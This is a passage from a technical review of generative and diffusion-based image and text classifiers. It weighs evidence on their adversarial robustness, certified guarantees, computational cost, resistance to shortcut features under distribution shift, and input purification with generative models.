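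The table gives accuracy on 512 random CIFAR-10 test pictures. The StAdv attack shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness. Both adversarially trained networks also learned from images generated by a diffusion model.

| Classifier | Unaltered | L∞ 8/255 | L2 0.5 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, L∞ | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% |
| Adversarial training, L2 | 95.90% | 53.32% | 84.77% | 5.08% |
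| Diffusion classifier alone | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% | 93.55% |
| First step, then a standard network | 87.89% | 71.68% | 75.00% | 87.50% |
| RDC | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 89.45% |

RDC's main advantage is that it resists several kinds of attack. The two adversarially trained networks were each trained on a different attack. Against each of these attacks, the network not trained on it was at least 15 points less accurate than the one that was, and both networks failed almost completely against StAdv. RDC wasn't trained on any attacks and was at least 75% accurate against all three, although the network trained on L2 attacks was more accurate than RDC against those.

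The StAdv column may overstate the diffusion classifier's robustness. The classifier's accuracy was identical with and without the attack, so the attack did not fool it on any picture it had labelled correctly. The classifier may really be resistant, since shifting pixels may have little effect on the error in the predicted noise. But StAdv was built to fool other kinds of network and may be badly suited to this one.

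The lead of 4.77 points over adversarial training under L∞ attacks amounts to about 24 pictures. With 512 pictures, chance alone puts an uncertainty of nearly 4 points either way on a figure near 75%, although testing both classifiers on the same pictures makes the comparison somewhat more precise. (The 75.67% can't be exact for a single run. Getting 387 pictures right would be 75.59%, and 388 would be 75.78%.)

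RDC also had higher robust accuracy than the best adversarially trained network in smaller tests on other datasets. On 128 pictures from CIFAR-100, it scored 53.12% against 42.67%. On 256 pictures from a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, it scored 58.40% against 56.64% at a limit of 4/255, a gap too small to mean much.

### How hard the attackers tried

AutoAttack can use the diffusion classifier's own gradients, so the 35.94% comes from a direct test. The added step is harder to attack because it follows a gradient itself, so differentiating through it requires second derivatives, which take a lot of memory. Chen and colleagues therefore mostly used Athalye and colleagues' approximation, which computes the gradient as if the step left the image unchanged.

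They could compute exact gradients only for a version of RDC with one step instead of five. Its robust accuracy was 69.53% with exact gradients and 69.92% with the approximation, and they concluded that the approximation was good enough. That was true for one step, but the approximation may get worse over five steps because the image moves further, and they could not test this. The one-step version's robust accuracy with exact gradients was also slightly below the adversarially trained network's 70.90%.

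The randomness in RDC could also be masking its gradients. Chen and colleagues tested a version of the first step that averaged over all noise levels instead of picking one at random. Followed by a standard network, this less random version kept only 2.34% accuracy under attack, compared with 71.68% for the random one. They argue that the randomness removes weak points by smoothing the classifier's response, but the same numbers would appear if it only made them harder for the attack to find.

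For RDC as a whole, the evidence favours their explanation. A slower version that evaluates each label separately kept 73.24% accuracy with the less random first step, compared with 80.07% for the random one. RDC's gradients also barely changed from one run to the next, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.98. Averaging the gradient over five or ten draws instead of one made no difference to its accuracy on 64 pictures. Chen and colleagues also tried an attack designed to produce pictures that the first step would leave alone because the model already assigns them a high likelihood. This attack was weaker than the standard one, leaving 77.54% accuracy.

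These tests have gaps, but they are much stronger than reusing attacks made against another network, as *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) did. It turned the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion into a CIFAR-10 classifier and tested it on 1,024 test pictures altered to fool a ResNet-50. With an L∞ limit of 0.05, or about 13/255, the diffusion classifier got 79.52% right when the pictures were altered with AutoAttack, but only 42.30% when they were altered with plain PGD.

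AutoAttack contains improved versions of PGD, so it should leave less accuracy than PGD against the model it targets. The reversed order here makes sense if the figures measure how well each attack transfers from ResNet-50 to a different model. Neither attack was designed around the diffusion classifier's own weaknesses. When Chen and colleagues' diffusion classifier was attacked through its own gradients, its accuracy fell to less than half of 79.52%, even with a smaller perturbation limit. The two classifiers use different diffusion models, but the comparison suggests how much reusing an attack can inflate a defence's measured robustness.

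*Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* also fine-tuned the model on altered pictures with their correct labels, which raised the two figures to 82.81% and 70.02%. The model performed best after 200 training steps. By 3,000 steps, its accuracy under the L∞ version of AutoAttack had fallen below its starting point. The training pictures contained the same kind of alteration as the test pictures, so the improvement is only weak evidence of how the model would perform against an attacker who adapts.

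### A guarantee from averaging over noise

A proof could establish that a classifier is robust, which testing it with attacks can't do. In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) tried to base such a proof on the averaging that every diffusion classifier does.

A network's output can jump from 0 to 1 after a tiny change to its input. Its average over noisy copies of the input can't. Suppose a program adds Gaussian noise of size σ to each pixel of x, many times over, and averages the outputs. If x moves by a small amount δ, the cloud of noisy copies moves too, but the old and new clouds overlap almost entirely, so most of the average stays the same. For an output between 0 and 1, the average can change by at most

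$$\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

With σ = 0.5 and a change of 0.1, that is 0.08, whatever the network does.

This is easier to apply to a diffusion classifier if the network predicts the clean image x instead of the noise, which gives the same information. If the prediction is h, the squared error expands to ‖h‖² − 2h·x + ‖x‖². The last term is the same for every label and cancels. The first two depend on the network only through averages over noise, so neither can change quickly. Chen and colleagues used this to derive a limit L on how much any class probability can change per unit of L2 distance. If the top class's probability exceeds the second's by g, no attack smaller than g/(2L) can change the label.

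This first guarantee is weak. The gap can't exceed 1, which caps the radius at 0.39, and the average radius was 0.156. The calculation assumes the attacker can make the top probability fall and the second-highest rise at the maximum rate throughout. In reality, they can change at the maximum rate only at some points, and probabilities close to 0 or 1 can change only slowly at first.

Randomized smoothing takes account of this. It builds a new classifier out of an existing one by adding noise of size σ to the input thousands of times, classifying every noisy copy and taking a vote. If the top class would get a share p_A of the votes in the long run, and every other class at most p_B, no change within an L2 radius of

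$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the winner. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve. With σ = 0.5, votes of 90% and 10% guarantee a radius of 0.64, and votes of 99% and 1% guarantee 1.16. More noise gives a larger radius for the same votes but makes the copies harder to classify. The program estimates the shares from a sample and uses cautious bounds on them, so the guarantee holds with high probability, not with certainty.

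The formula works for any classifier, but the votes will be lopsided only if the classifier handles noisy pictures well. The original diffusion classifier was designed for clean ones. Chen and colleagues derived an ELBO for pictures that already contain noise, in which the sum starts at the picture's own noise level instead of at zero. In their best version, the network first estimates the clean picture without using a label. The program then adds more noise to the noisy picture, has the network remove all the noise under each label, and votes for the label whose results come closest to the first estimate.

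The table shows the share of 512 CIFAR-10 pictures that each method classified correctly with a guarantee at the given radius. DensePure, the strongest earlier method at radii 0.25 and 0.5, removes the noise with a diffusion model and passes the result to a standard classifier. It also used extra training data.

| L2 radius | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed diffusion classifier | 82.2% | 70.7% | 54.5% | 38.2% |
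| DensePure | 76.6% | 64.6% | 50.4% | 37.4% |

A better attack can't lower these figures. The ABS guarantee from 2018 depended on a search finding the closest image, whereas this one has only a small, known chance of error from sampling. On ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, the method's certified accuracy was 46.3% at a radius of 0.25 and 38.3% at 0.5, compared with 37.5% and 31.5% for the best earlier methods in the comparison.

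However, the guarantee doesn't confirm RDC's 75.67%, because it applies to a different classifier and to L2 changes. An L∞ change of 8/255, the limit used to test RDC, can have an L2 size of 1.74, far beyond the radii in the table. The smoothed classifier has a guaranteed accuracy of 54.5% at a radius of 0.75, which covers every L∞ change only up to about 3.5/255.

### What each answer costs

A diffusion classifier runs its network once for every combination of label and noise level. On one graphics card, Chen and colleagues measured 9.76 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture, compared with 0.01 seconds for an adversarially trained network. The time is proportional to the number of classes, so ImageNet's thousand classes would take about 16 minutes per picture at the same speed per run.

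Certification multiplies the number of network runs by the number of votes. Chen and colleagues used 10,000 votes per CIFAR-10 picture and up to 1,000 noise levels. They report a total of 10⁹ network runs, but 10,000 votes, 1,000 levels and ten labels multiply to 10⁸. Even 10⁸ runs would take more than a day per picture at one millisecond each.

The network that predicts the noise for all labels at once removes the dependence on the number of classes. It cut RDC's time from 9.86 to 1.43 seconds, but robust accuracy fell from 80.07% to 75.67%, the figure Chen and colleagues give as their main result. The network also needs extra training.

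Other methods rule out labels early. *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* tried all ten labels at 50 noise levels, dropped the worst five and tested the rest at 500 levels, which took about 3,000 runs instead of 10,000. *Just Leaf It* (2024) arranges the labels in a hierarchy and discards whole branches, which made classification roughly 60% faster at about the same accuracy (65.16%, against 64.90% for the full search). An attacker might exploit such shortcuts, since getting the correct label discarded in the quick first round would be enough to cause an error.

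For certification, Chen and colleagues combined early elimination with using the same noisy picture for every label. If each label gets its own random noise, part of the difference between the labels' errors is due to chance. Sharing the noisy picture removes most of this chance variation, and as few as 8 noise levels then gave the same accuracy on unaltered pictures. Together, the two changes reduced computation tenfold on CIFAR-10 and a thousandfold on ImageNet without loss of certified accuracy.

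The largest speed-up comes from *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Zero-Shot Generative Classification* (2024), whose method classifies an ImageNet picture 30,000 times faster than earlier diffusion classifiers and is 10 points more accurate. Diffusion classifiers are therefore no longer too slow for ordinary pictures, but a fast version may resist attacks less well. When Chen and colleagues reduced the number of noise levels in their original diffusion classifier, accuracy on unaltered pictures hardly changed, but accuracy on attacked pictures fell significantly.

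*Efficient Image-to-Image Diffusion Classifier for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) attacked a design that needs less compute, and tested it on more of the CIFAR-10 images than most work of this kind. It reports results competitive with RDC from a much smaller network, and a robust accuracy about 32 points above that of a ResNet-18. That gain was measured using attacks with the same approximate gradients that leave RDC's figure in doubt.

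The amount of computation required also affects which defence a developer would choose. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a way of cleaning inputs, reports that RDC needs several hundred times as much computation as its own method. It adds that a cleaning step can go in front of any existing model, whereas RDC can only classify.

### Whether the 75.67% has held

Nobody appears to have broken RDC since it came out in 2023, but the main re-evaluations of diffusion-based defences have tested other methods. *CausalDiff* (2024) lists the same 75.67% in a comparison of results under approximate gradients. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, say that diffusion classifiers are adversarially robust and rely less on misleading features, but that they need too much computation for full evaluation on datasets such as ImageNet to be practical.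 RDC uses both randomness and optimization when it classifies. RobustBench, the standard public ranking of robust classifiers, doesn't accept defences that use either, because adaptive attacks have so often broken them.

The re-evaluations do show how misleading approximate gradients can be. Most of them concern DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it before a standard network classifies the image. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) measured DiffPure's robust accuracy at 86.08% under approximate gradients and 41.76% under exact ones. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a figure of 16.8% for a diffusion defence once the attacker also controls the randomness. Chen and colleagues relied on approximate gradients for RDC, but in the same paper they used exact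 gradients to lower DiffPure's accuracy from a reported 71.29% to 44.53%.

MimicDiffusion is a closer parallel to RDC. It generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. As with RDC's first step, an attacker needs second derivatives to get the exact gradient. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found in *DiffBreak* that MimicDiffusion's original evaluation had left out these derivatives. With the correct gradients, robust accuracy fell from 92.67% to 25.78%, even when the defence took a majority vote over 128 generated copies.

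RDC's measured robustness would probably fall less than MimicDiffusion's under an attack with exact gradients. MimicDiffusion's output depends on the input only through the guidance, so an attack that ignored the guidance had almost no useful gradient. RDC starts from the input and changes each pixel by at most 8/255, so assuming that its first step leaves the input unchanged is a much better approximation, and in the one-step test it was nearly exact. No independent group has tested RDC's 75.67% with exact gradients. On present evidence that figure is an upper limit, and the true one could be below that of the best adversarially trained network in the original comparison.

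Such a test now looks feasible. Memory limited Chen and colleagues to a single step. Du and colleagues avoid that limit by storing only the intermediate images and recomputing everything else as they work backwards. This keeps memory use constant however many steps the defence takes, but roughly doubles the computing time.

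## Relying on the right features when conditions change

Distribution shift often causes errors through shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not in use. For example, networks often misclassify cows that aren't standing on grass, because most cows in their training photographs were. *Chroma-VAE* (Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) describes a more worrying case, in which a network meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays learned to recognize the metal tokens that different hospitals place in their scans. The tokens helped it guess the diagnosis because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others.

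Average accuracy can hide a classifier's reliance on the wrong features. In Waterbirds, a standard benchmark, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. A classifier that used only the background would get most pictures right but miss nearly all the exceptions. Researchers therefore divide the pictures into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background, and report accuracy on the group where it is lowest.

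Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) argue in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* that generative classifiers depend less on shortcuts because they have to account for the whole input.

### How a shortcut can end learning early

A discriminative classifier trains by reducing −log p(y|x), and each picture pulls on the scores in proportion to 1 − p(y|x). Suppose 95 of 100 training pictures have the expected background, and the network uses the background alone to give those 95 a probability of 0.99 for the correct label. The other five then get 0.01 for their correct label. Each ordinary picture now has a pull of 0.01 and each exception has a pull of 0.99, so the five exceptions supply 84% of the total. A large network can fit five pictures by memorizing incidental details. The loss is then low on all 100 pictures, so further training does little to teach the network what waterbirds look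 like.

With the generative loss, −log p(x|y), by contrast, a model that has learned only the background can always reduce its loss by learning more about the bird, because it still predicts the bird's pixels badly.

*Generative Question Answering* (Lewis and Fan, 2019) had made the same argument about finding answers in a text. Lewis and Fan trained models on questions about dates where each passage contained only one date, so a model could answer without reading the question. They tested the models on passages with several dates. Two discriminative models gave exactly the right answer 35% and 40% of the time, hardly better than always choosing the first date (35%). Their generative model, which picks the answer that best predicts the words of the question, was right 65% of the time.

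However, a model can learn a feature without giving it the right weight. On the full dataset, Lewis and Fan's model scored 72.3% after generative training alone and 76.8% after further training to prefer the correct answer over wrong ones. Fetaya and colleagues' work on flows suggests that the extra step helps because the label accounts for so little of an image's likelihood that a model can describe images well and still make poor use of the label.

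### From modelling a feature to weighting it

Li and colleagues studied the weighting with artificial data in which the label y is +1 or −1. A core feature follows a normal distribution with mean y and standard deviation σ. A shortcut feature equals yB in 90% of cases and −yB in the rest, where B sets its size. Another 1,024 features are noise.

Their generative classifier was linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which fits a normal distribution to each class and assumes that both have the same spread. For the shortcut, the class means are ±0.8B and the variance is 0.36B². With unlimited data the noise drops out, and the log-odds of the label +1 are

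$$\log\frac{p(x\mid +1)}{p(x\mid -1)}=\frac{2\,x_{\text{core}}}{\sigma^2}+\frac{1.6\,x_{\text{shortcut}}}{0.36\,B}$$

With σ = 0.15, a typical core value of 1 contributes 89 and the shortcut only 4.4, so the shortcut almost never determines the label. With σ = 0.6, the contributions are 5.6 and 4.4. The table shows the formula's results for σ = 0.6.

| Classifier, σ = 0.6 | Shortcut agrees with label | Shortcut conflicts | Overall |
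|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | 99.9% | 63% | 96.2% |
| Exact Bayes's rule | 99.0% | 84% | 97.5% |
| Core feature only | 95.2% | 95% | 95.2% |

LDA gives the shortcut too much weight because it fits a bell curve to a feature that has only two values. But even a perfect generative classifier uses the shortcut, since it does help predict the label in the training data. Generative classifiers give more weight to features that consistently agree with the label, which protects them against the shortcut only if the core feature is the most consistent one.

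With limited data, the noise matters too. In simulations with σ = 0.15, logistic regression, a simple discriminative classifier, relied heavily on the shortcut until it had thousands of examples, while LDA gave the shortcut almost no weight after 16 examples. When Li and colleagues raised σ to 0.6, LDA did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and shifted data. They then fixed the training set at 32 examples and varied the strength of the noise and the shortcut. Strong noise favoured LDA on both kinds of data, because logistic regression used the noise to memorize examples. Weak noise favoured logistic regression on both. At intermediate noise levels, with a strong enough shortcut, logistic regression did better on ordinary data and LDA did better on shifted data.

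Li and colleagues use the benchmark results to match their real benchmarks to these regions. The strength of the noise or the shortcut in a collection of photographs is hard to measure, so the model is more useful for explaining a result than for helping a developer choose a classifier beforehand.

In *Generative vs Discriminative?*, Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) at Amazon object to comparing LDA with logistic regression, because LDA computes its solution directly and suits Gaussian data, whereas logistic regression has to search for a solution and may find a poor one. They instead compared two small neural networks trained in the same way on similar data, a discriminative one with 17,410 parameters and a generative one with 18,440. The discriminative network did better on average and on the worst group at every training set size. Adding noise features reduced the generative network to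 near-random guessing, the opposite of what happened with LDA.

The generative network in this test predicts each feature with a single bell curve, but the shortcut has two peaks within each class, so the network can't represent the shortcut correctly however long it trains. LDA has the same limitation, which is harmless when the core feature is reliable enough. Kasa and colleagues have therefore shown that a generative classifier with a poor model of the data can depend on shortcuts more than a discriminative one does. A diffusion model might do better because it can represent several peaks.

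### Results on five benchmarks

In their main experiments, Li and colleagues used four image benchmarks and one text benchmark. The task in CelebA is to classify whether a person's hair is blond, and few of the blond people are men. Camelyon contains microscope slides, with training slides from three hospitals and test slides from another. FMoW contains satellite images. Its test images come from later years than its training images, and accuracy is reported for the region where it is lowest. The task in CivilComments is to classify whether an online comment is toxic, and groups are defined by the identities that comments mention.

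The image classifiers were diffusion models, which choose the label with the lowest denoising error. (The published formula for log p(x|y) omits the minus sign before this error. Taken literally, it would select the label with the highest error, but the program correctly selects the one with the lowest.) Li and colleagues trained all the classifiers from scratch and kept the diffusion models' default settings. They chose among versions of each model by accuracy on ordinary validation data, without using any knowledge of the shift.

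The table compares standard discriminative training, the best of three remedies for shortcuts, and the generative classifier. "Shifted" means the worst group, the new hospital or the worst region, depending on the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Standard, ordinary | Standard, shifted | Best remedy, shifted | Generative, ordinary | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
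| CelebA | 92.4% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier has the highest shifted accuracy on all five, but the gains vary widely. On CelebA, the best remedy simply samples both labels equally often in training. It comes within half a point of the generative classifier's shifted accuracy and is more accurate on ordinary data (94.1%). The diffusion classifier also treats the labels as equally common, because it compares denoising errors without adding log p(y). This may explain much of its lead over standard training on CelebA.

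Li and colleagues also tested the remedies without the group labels they normally use, because developers rarely know which shift to expect. According to *SAGE* (2026), a method called DFR normally retrains a network's last layer on data balanced across the groups, and another called JTT uses such data to choose its settings. Withholding the labels is a reasonable test for an unknown shortcut, but these methods could do better when the shortcut is known.

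Taori and colleagues' measure counts only the accuracy on shifted data beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy predicts. By that measure, the generative classifiers did better than expected on CelebA and CivilComments, and perhaps on Camelyon, where results were noisy. On Waterbirds and FMoW, they followed the same trend as the discriminative models. The 47-point gain on Waterbirds was therefore in line with higher ordinary accuracy, and a discriminative classifier that reached 96.8% might have made a similar gain, though none of those tested did.

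### Text, and two opposite results

For text, Li and colleagues used an autoregressive model, which predicts each word from the words before it. They replaced the marker that normally opens a text with one that stands for the class. To classify a comment, the program runs the model once for each label and adds up the log-probabilities of the words:

$$\log p(x\mid y)=\sum_{i}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i},y)$$

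Suppose the three words of a comment have probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 under "toxic", and 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01 under "non-toxic". The product of the probabilities is 2.5 times as high under "toxic", so the program chooses that label. But only about 11% of the comments in CivilComments are toxic, and with that base rate, Bayes's rule gives "toxic" a probability of 24%.

The text classifier, as Li and colleagues describe it, leaves out this correction, which may explain its odd results. Calling every comment non-toxic would be right about 89% of the time, but the generative classifier was right only 79.8% of the time. Toxic comments make up only about 11% of the total, so even if it missed all of them, it must also have flagged many harmless ones. Flagging more comments also catches more toxic ones, so if the hardest group consists of toxic comments, some of the gain on it may come from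 a lower threshold rather than better features.

Kasa and colleagues tested the same kind of classifier on the same benchmark and got the opposite result. Both teams also trained a version with the label at the end of the text. That version learns to predict the words without the label as input, and then the label from the words. The table gives ordinary accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy.

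| Model | Label first (generative) | Label last |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 42 million parameters | 79.8% / 61.4% | 91.7% / 35.4% |
| Kasa and colleagues, 30 million | 89.7% / 27.1% | 91.6% / 52.9% |
| Kasa and colleagues, 120 million | 90.0% / 36.7% | 92.1% / 54.0% |

A difference in thresholds could account for much of the first column, because Li and colleagues selected models by an accuracy that counts both labels equally, while Kasa and colleagues used a score that gives more weight to the common label. It can't account for the second column, where models with almost the same ordinary accuracy differ by more than 17 points on the worst group. Across many training runs, Li and colleagues also found that generative models had higher worst-group accuracy than discriminative ones at a given ordinary accuracy. Varying the threshold of each trained model would be a cleaner test, but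 neither paper reports one.

Some of the evidence against generative text classifiers is weaker than it looks. Kasa and colleagues' smallest generative model scored 0% on the worst group, which they call complete failure. But its overall accuracy of 88.6% and F1 score of 0.833 are exactly what it would get by labelling every comment non-toxic. A model that has learned nothing about toxicity can't show whether generative training encourages shortcuts.

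They also had a language model rewrite film reviews so that 90% of the positive ones were in Gen Z slang and 90% of the negative ones in mock-Shakespearean English. When they broke this link in testing, the worst-group accuracy of a generative GPT-2 fell to nearly zero, compared with about 27% for BERT, a discriminative network. The gap grew steadily with the strength of the link, which does suggest reliance on style. However, GPT-2 and BERT differ in design and earlier training as well as in how they classify. (The paper also gives both an overall accuracy of about 90%. That can't come from a test set with randomly assigned styles, where failing on one of four similar-sized groups would cap accuracy near 75%.)

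Older work gives another reason to expect mixed results, since the better type of classifier can depend on the amount of training data. *Generative or Discriminative?* (2025) traces the comparison between generative and discriminative classifiers back to Bradley Efron's 1975 analysis of logistic regression and discriminant analysis. In 2001, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan found that naive Bayes, a simple generative classifier, learns faster from few examples than logistic regression, a discriminative one, but ends with a higher error.

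### Other explanations for the gains

Li and colleagues checked whether the generative models kept learning from ordinary examples. On CivilComments, they measured how strongly each comment affected the model's weights during training. In the discriminative model, the effect of the common group soon vanished, while that of the minority group started high and then declined. In the generative model, the two groups' effects stayed similar and rose slightly. This fits the first half of the argument, but it doesn't show what the model was learning, because a generative model can always get better at predicting some detail, even one unrelated to the label.

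They also used the label-last version in the table above to test whether learning to predict text simply gives a model better features. Its worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, no better than the 35.7% of the same network trained only to predict the label. In their experiments, at least, the benefit appeared only when the model predicted the words from the label.

Size and architecture are harder to rule out for images. The diffusion model had 395 million parameters, while the standard ResNet-50 had 26 million. Larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds or Camelyon, and on FMoW only the first increase in size helped. But even the largest, ResNet-152, has only about 60 million parameters, and no ResNet has the diffusion model's architecture.

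The diffusion models weren't trained entirely from scratch either, because they worked on images compressed by a VAE that other researchers had trained on more data. When Li and colleagues replaced this VAE with a simple compression method fitted separately to each dataset, accuracy at Camelyon's unseen hospital rose from 90.8% to 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%. They concluded that the pretrained VAE gave no consistent advantage. That is fair across the datasets they tried, but on Waterbirds more than a third of the gain over standard training depended on it.

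Most developers start with a pretrained network, so training everything from scratch makes the discriminative classifiers weaker than they would be in practice. Li and colleagues tested one pretrained network, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CelebA. Pretraining helped, but at a given accuracy on ordinary data, the network's accuracy on shifted data was still much lower than the generative classifier's. This comparison covers only one network and one dataset, and stronger pretrained networks exist, so the generative classifier's advantage may not hold more generally.

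### Does it hold for other generators?

Yang and colleagues had already found a generative classifier that failed badly. They added a small blue patch to 90% of the pictures of blond people in CelebA, then tested with the patch on pictures of people who weren't blond. A discriminative network scored 4.45% and a VAE trained to model each class scored 3.95%. With no patches, the VAE scored only 61%, against 91% for the discriminative network, so the VAE had learned little about hair. By Li and colleagues' own account, a generative classifier should also favour the most consistent features, such as a patch that is identical in every picture.

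Yang and colleagues used a VAE to reduce reliance on the shortcut. They trained a classifier on one part of the latent vector while training the VAE to reconstruct the image from the whole vector. The patch takes little information to encode and predicts the label well, so it was encoded mostly in the first part. A second classifier that used only the remaining part scored 87.24% with the patches reversed. On chest X-rays, the same method raised worst-group accuracy from 10.3% to 57.8% but lowered average accuracy from 85.0% to 59.9%, partly because the VAE modelled X-rays poorly.

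Newer image generators also differ in how well they resist distribution shift when used as classifiers. Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, classified images with VAR, an autoregressive model that builds an image from coarse to fine. Their classifier needed far less computation than a diffusion classifier but didn't show the same resistance. They suspect that VAR makes too little use of the label, as Fetaya and colleagues found with flows.

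*Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification* (Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk, 2026) gives the closest comparison with a strong pretrained network. It uses RandAR, which cuts an image into 256 pieces and can predict them in any order. A single order tends to make the classifier depend on one part of the object. Averaging the log-likelihood over 20 random orders raised accuracy from 67.0% to 76.9% on ImageNet, and from 35.1% to 46.9% on drawings and other renditions of the same objects. The table compares larger models, all trained on ImageNet with similar transformer designs. DINOv2 learns features without labels and then fits a simple classifier to them. DiT is a diffusion model.

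| Test images | DINOv2 | RandAR | DiT | VAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 82.7% | 81.3% | 77.2% | 63.0% |
| Drawings and other renditions | 48.6% | 53.0% | 40.2% | 22.2% |
| Sketches | 35.4% | 45.9% | 36.7% | 15.3% |
| Added noise | 50.0% | 65.2% | 50.5% | 14.6% |
| JPEG compression | 75.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 33.6% |
| Photographs that fooled an older network | 34.5% | 23.3% | 15.3% | 9.0% |

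RandAR beats DINOv2 on renditions, sketches and noise, although it is slightly less accurate on ordinary images, so its advantage can't be due to a weak baseline or extra training data. It does clearly worse than DINOv2 on the photographs that fooled an older network. The diffusion model, the type Li and colleagues used, matches or trails DINOv2 on every row except sketches, where it leads by 1.3 points. Among the smaller models in the same study, an ordinary supervised transformer handled noise better than RandAR (62.0% against 58.9%). How well a generative classifier handles a shift therefore depends on both the generator and the shift.

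These benchmarks also represent real use only to a limited extent. Waterbirds consists of birds cut out and pasted onto new backgrounds, and Camelyon tests classifiers on slides from only one unfamiliar hospital. For each image benchmark, the diffusion classifier's plotted results come from checkpoints of one training run, so they don't show how much results vary between runs. On Camelyon, a smaller generative model did significantly better at the new hospital than one 5.5 times as large, whereas on FMoW and CivilComments the larger models did better. Without labelled slides from the new hospital, a developer might well have chosen the larger model for Camelyon, even though it did worse.

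## Cleaning an input with a generative model before classifying it

Purification uses a generative model to repair an input before passing it to the developer's existing classifier. A generative classifier would replace that classifier, and is often slower or less accurate. Because the generative model used for purification does not compare classes, one model trained on unlabelled images can protect any classifier of such images, without retraining and without assumptions about the attack.

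The argument for purification is that natural images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images. If adversarial changes push an image off this set, moving it to the nearest natural image should mostly undo them. Suppose the natural images around a CIFAR-10 picture vary in 30 independent directions, out of the 3,072 that the pixel values allow. Projecting a change in a random direction onto the set would then leave about a tenth of its length (√(30/3072)).

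Schott and colleagues objected that many adversarial examples still look like normal images, so projection doesn't change them, and that the classifier after the generator is as vulnerable as before. In the example, an attacker who knows about the projection can make the whole change along the 30 natural directions, so projection doesn't shorten it. Schott and colleagues' own model, ABS, has no separate classifier to attack.

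### Moving to the nearest plausible image

*PixelDefend* (2017) used a model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it. The method works through the image, choosing probable pixel values within a set distance of the original ones. Used in front of an ordinary network, it had a reported accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10 under L∞ changes of 0.031, or about 8/255. The paper dismissed attacks on the whole pipeline because the gradient vanishes over so many steps and takes a lot of computation. Athalye and colleagues attacked it using their approximate gradient instead, and accuracy fell to 9%. Putting PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained network made that network no more robust.

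*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) replaces the input with the closest image that a GAN can produce. It searches for that image in the same way as classification by synthesis, but it uses a single generator for all the classes and doesn't use the distance to choose the label. It runs 200 steps of gradient descent from each of ten random latent vectors and passes the best match to the classifier. A longer search copies unaltered digits more closely, but classification accuracy on attacked digits eventually drops because the generator starts to reproduce the attack too.

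The table shows the accuracy of one of their classifiers on FashionMNIST. Both attackers take a single gradient step that changes each pixel by up to 0.3. One has full knowledge of the classifier and the defence. The other sees only the classifier's labels and attacks a substitute network trained on them. The ranges in the table cover two such substitutes.

| Attacker | No defence | Defense-GAN |
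|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge | 10.2% | 87.9% |
| Labels only | 36.5–51.3% | 47.9–58.6% |

Attackers normally do better against an undefended classifier when they know more about it. Against Defense-GAN, an attacker who knows everything does far worse than one who knows almost nothing, even though the better-informed attacker could also use a substitute model. The full-knowledge attack must therefore have missed errors, which is a clear sign of gradient masking. Samangouei and colleagues presented the difficulty of computing a gradient through 200 search steps as a strength of the method.

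Defense-GAN was the one defence that Athalye and colleagues broke only partially; their attack succeeded 45% of the time. They also found adversarial examples among the generator's outputs. A perfect projection would return such an image unchanged, consistent with Schott and colleagues' first objection. Defense-GAN's imperfect search finds a slightly different image, which can make the attack fail. *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017) got around this by searching for generated images that still fool the classifier, on average, after small random changes to the latent vector.

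### Adding noise and removing it

DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, needs no search. It mixes the attacked image x_a with random noise ε,

$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\varepsilon$$

and a diffusion model then removes the noise step by step. A higher noise level t* means a smaller α. The noise is meant to drown the adversarial change, and the diffusion model fills in the lost detail with something plausible.

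Suppose the natural data are −1 and +1, in equal shares, and an attacker has moved a +1 to 0.8. A simple denoiser sends every positive number to +1 and every negative number to −1. With α = 0.9, the result is +1, with no trace of the attack, about 99% of the time. With α = 0.5, the result is −1 about 21% of the time. Even an unattacked +1 becomes −1 about 16% of the time. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, call this purification error.

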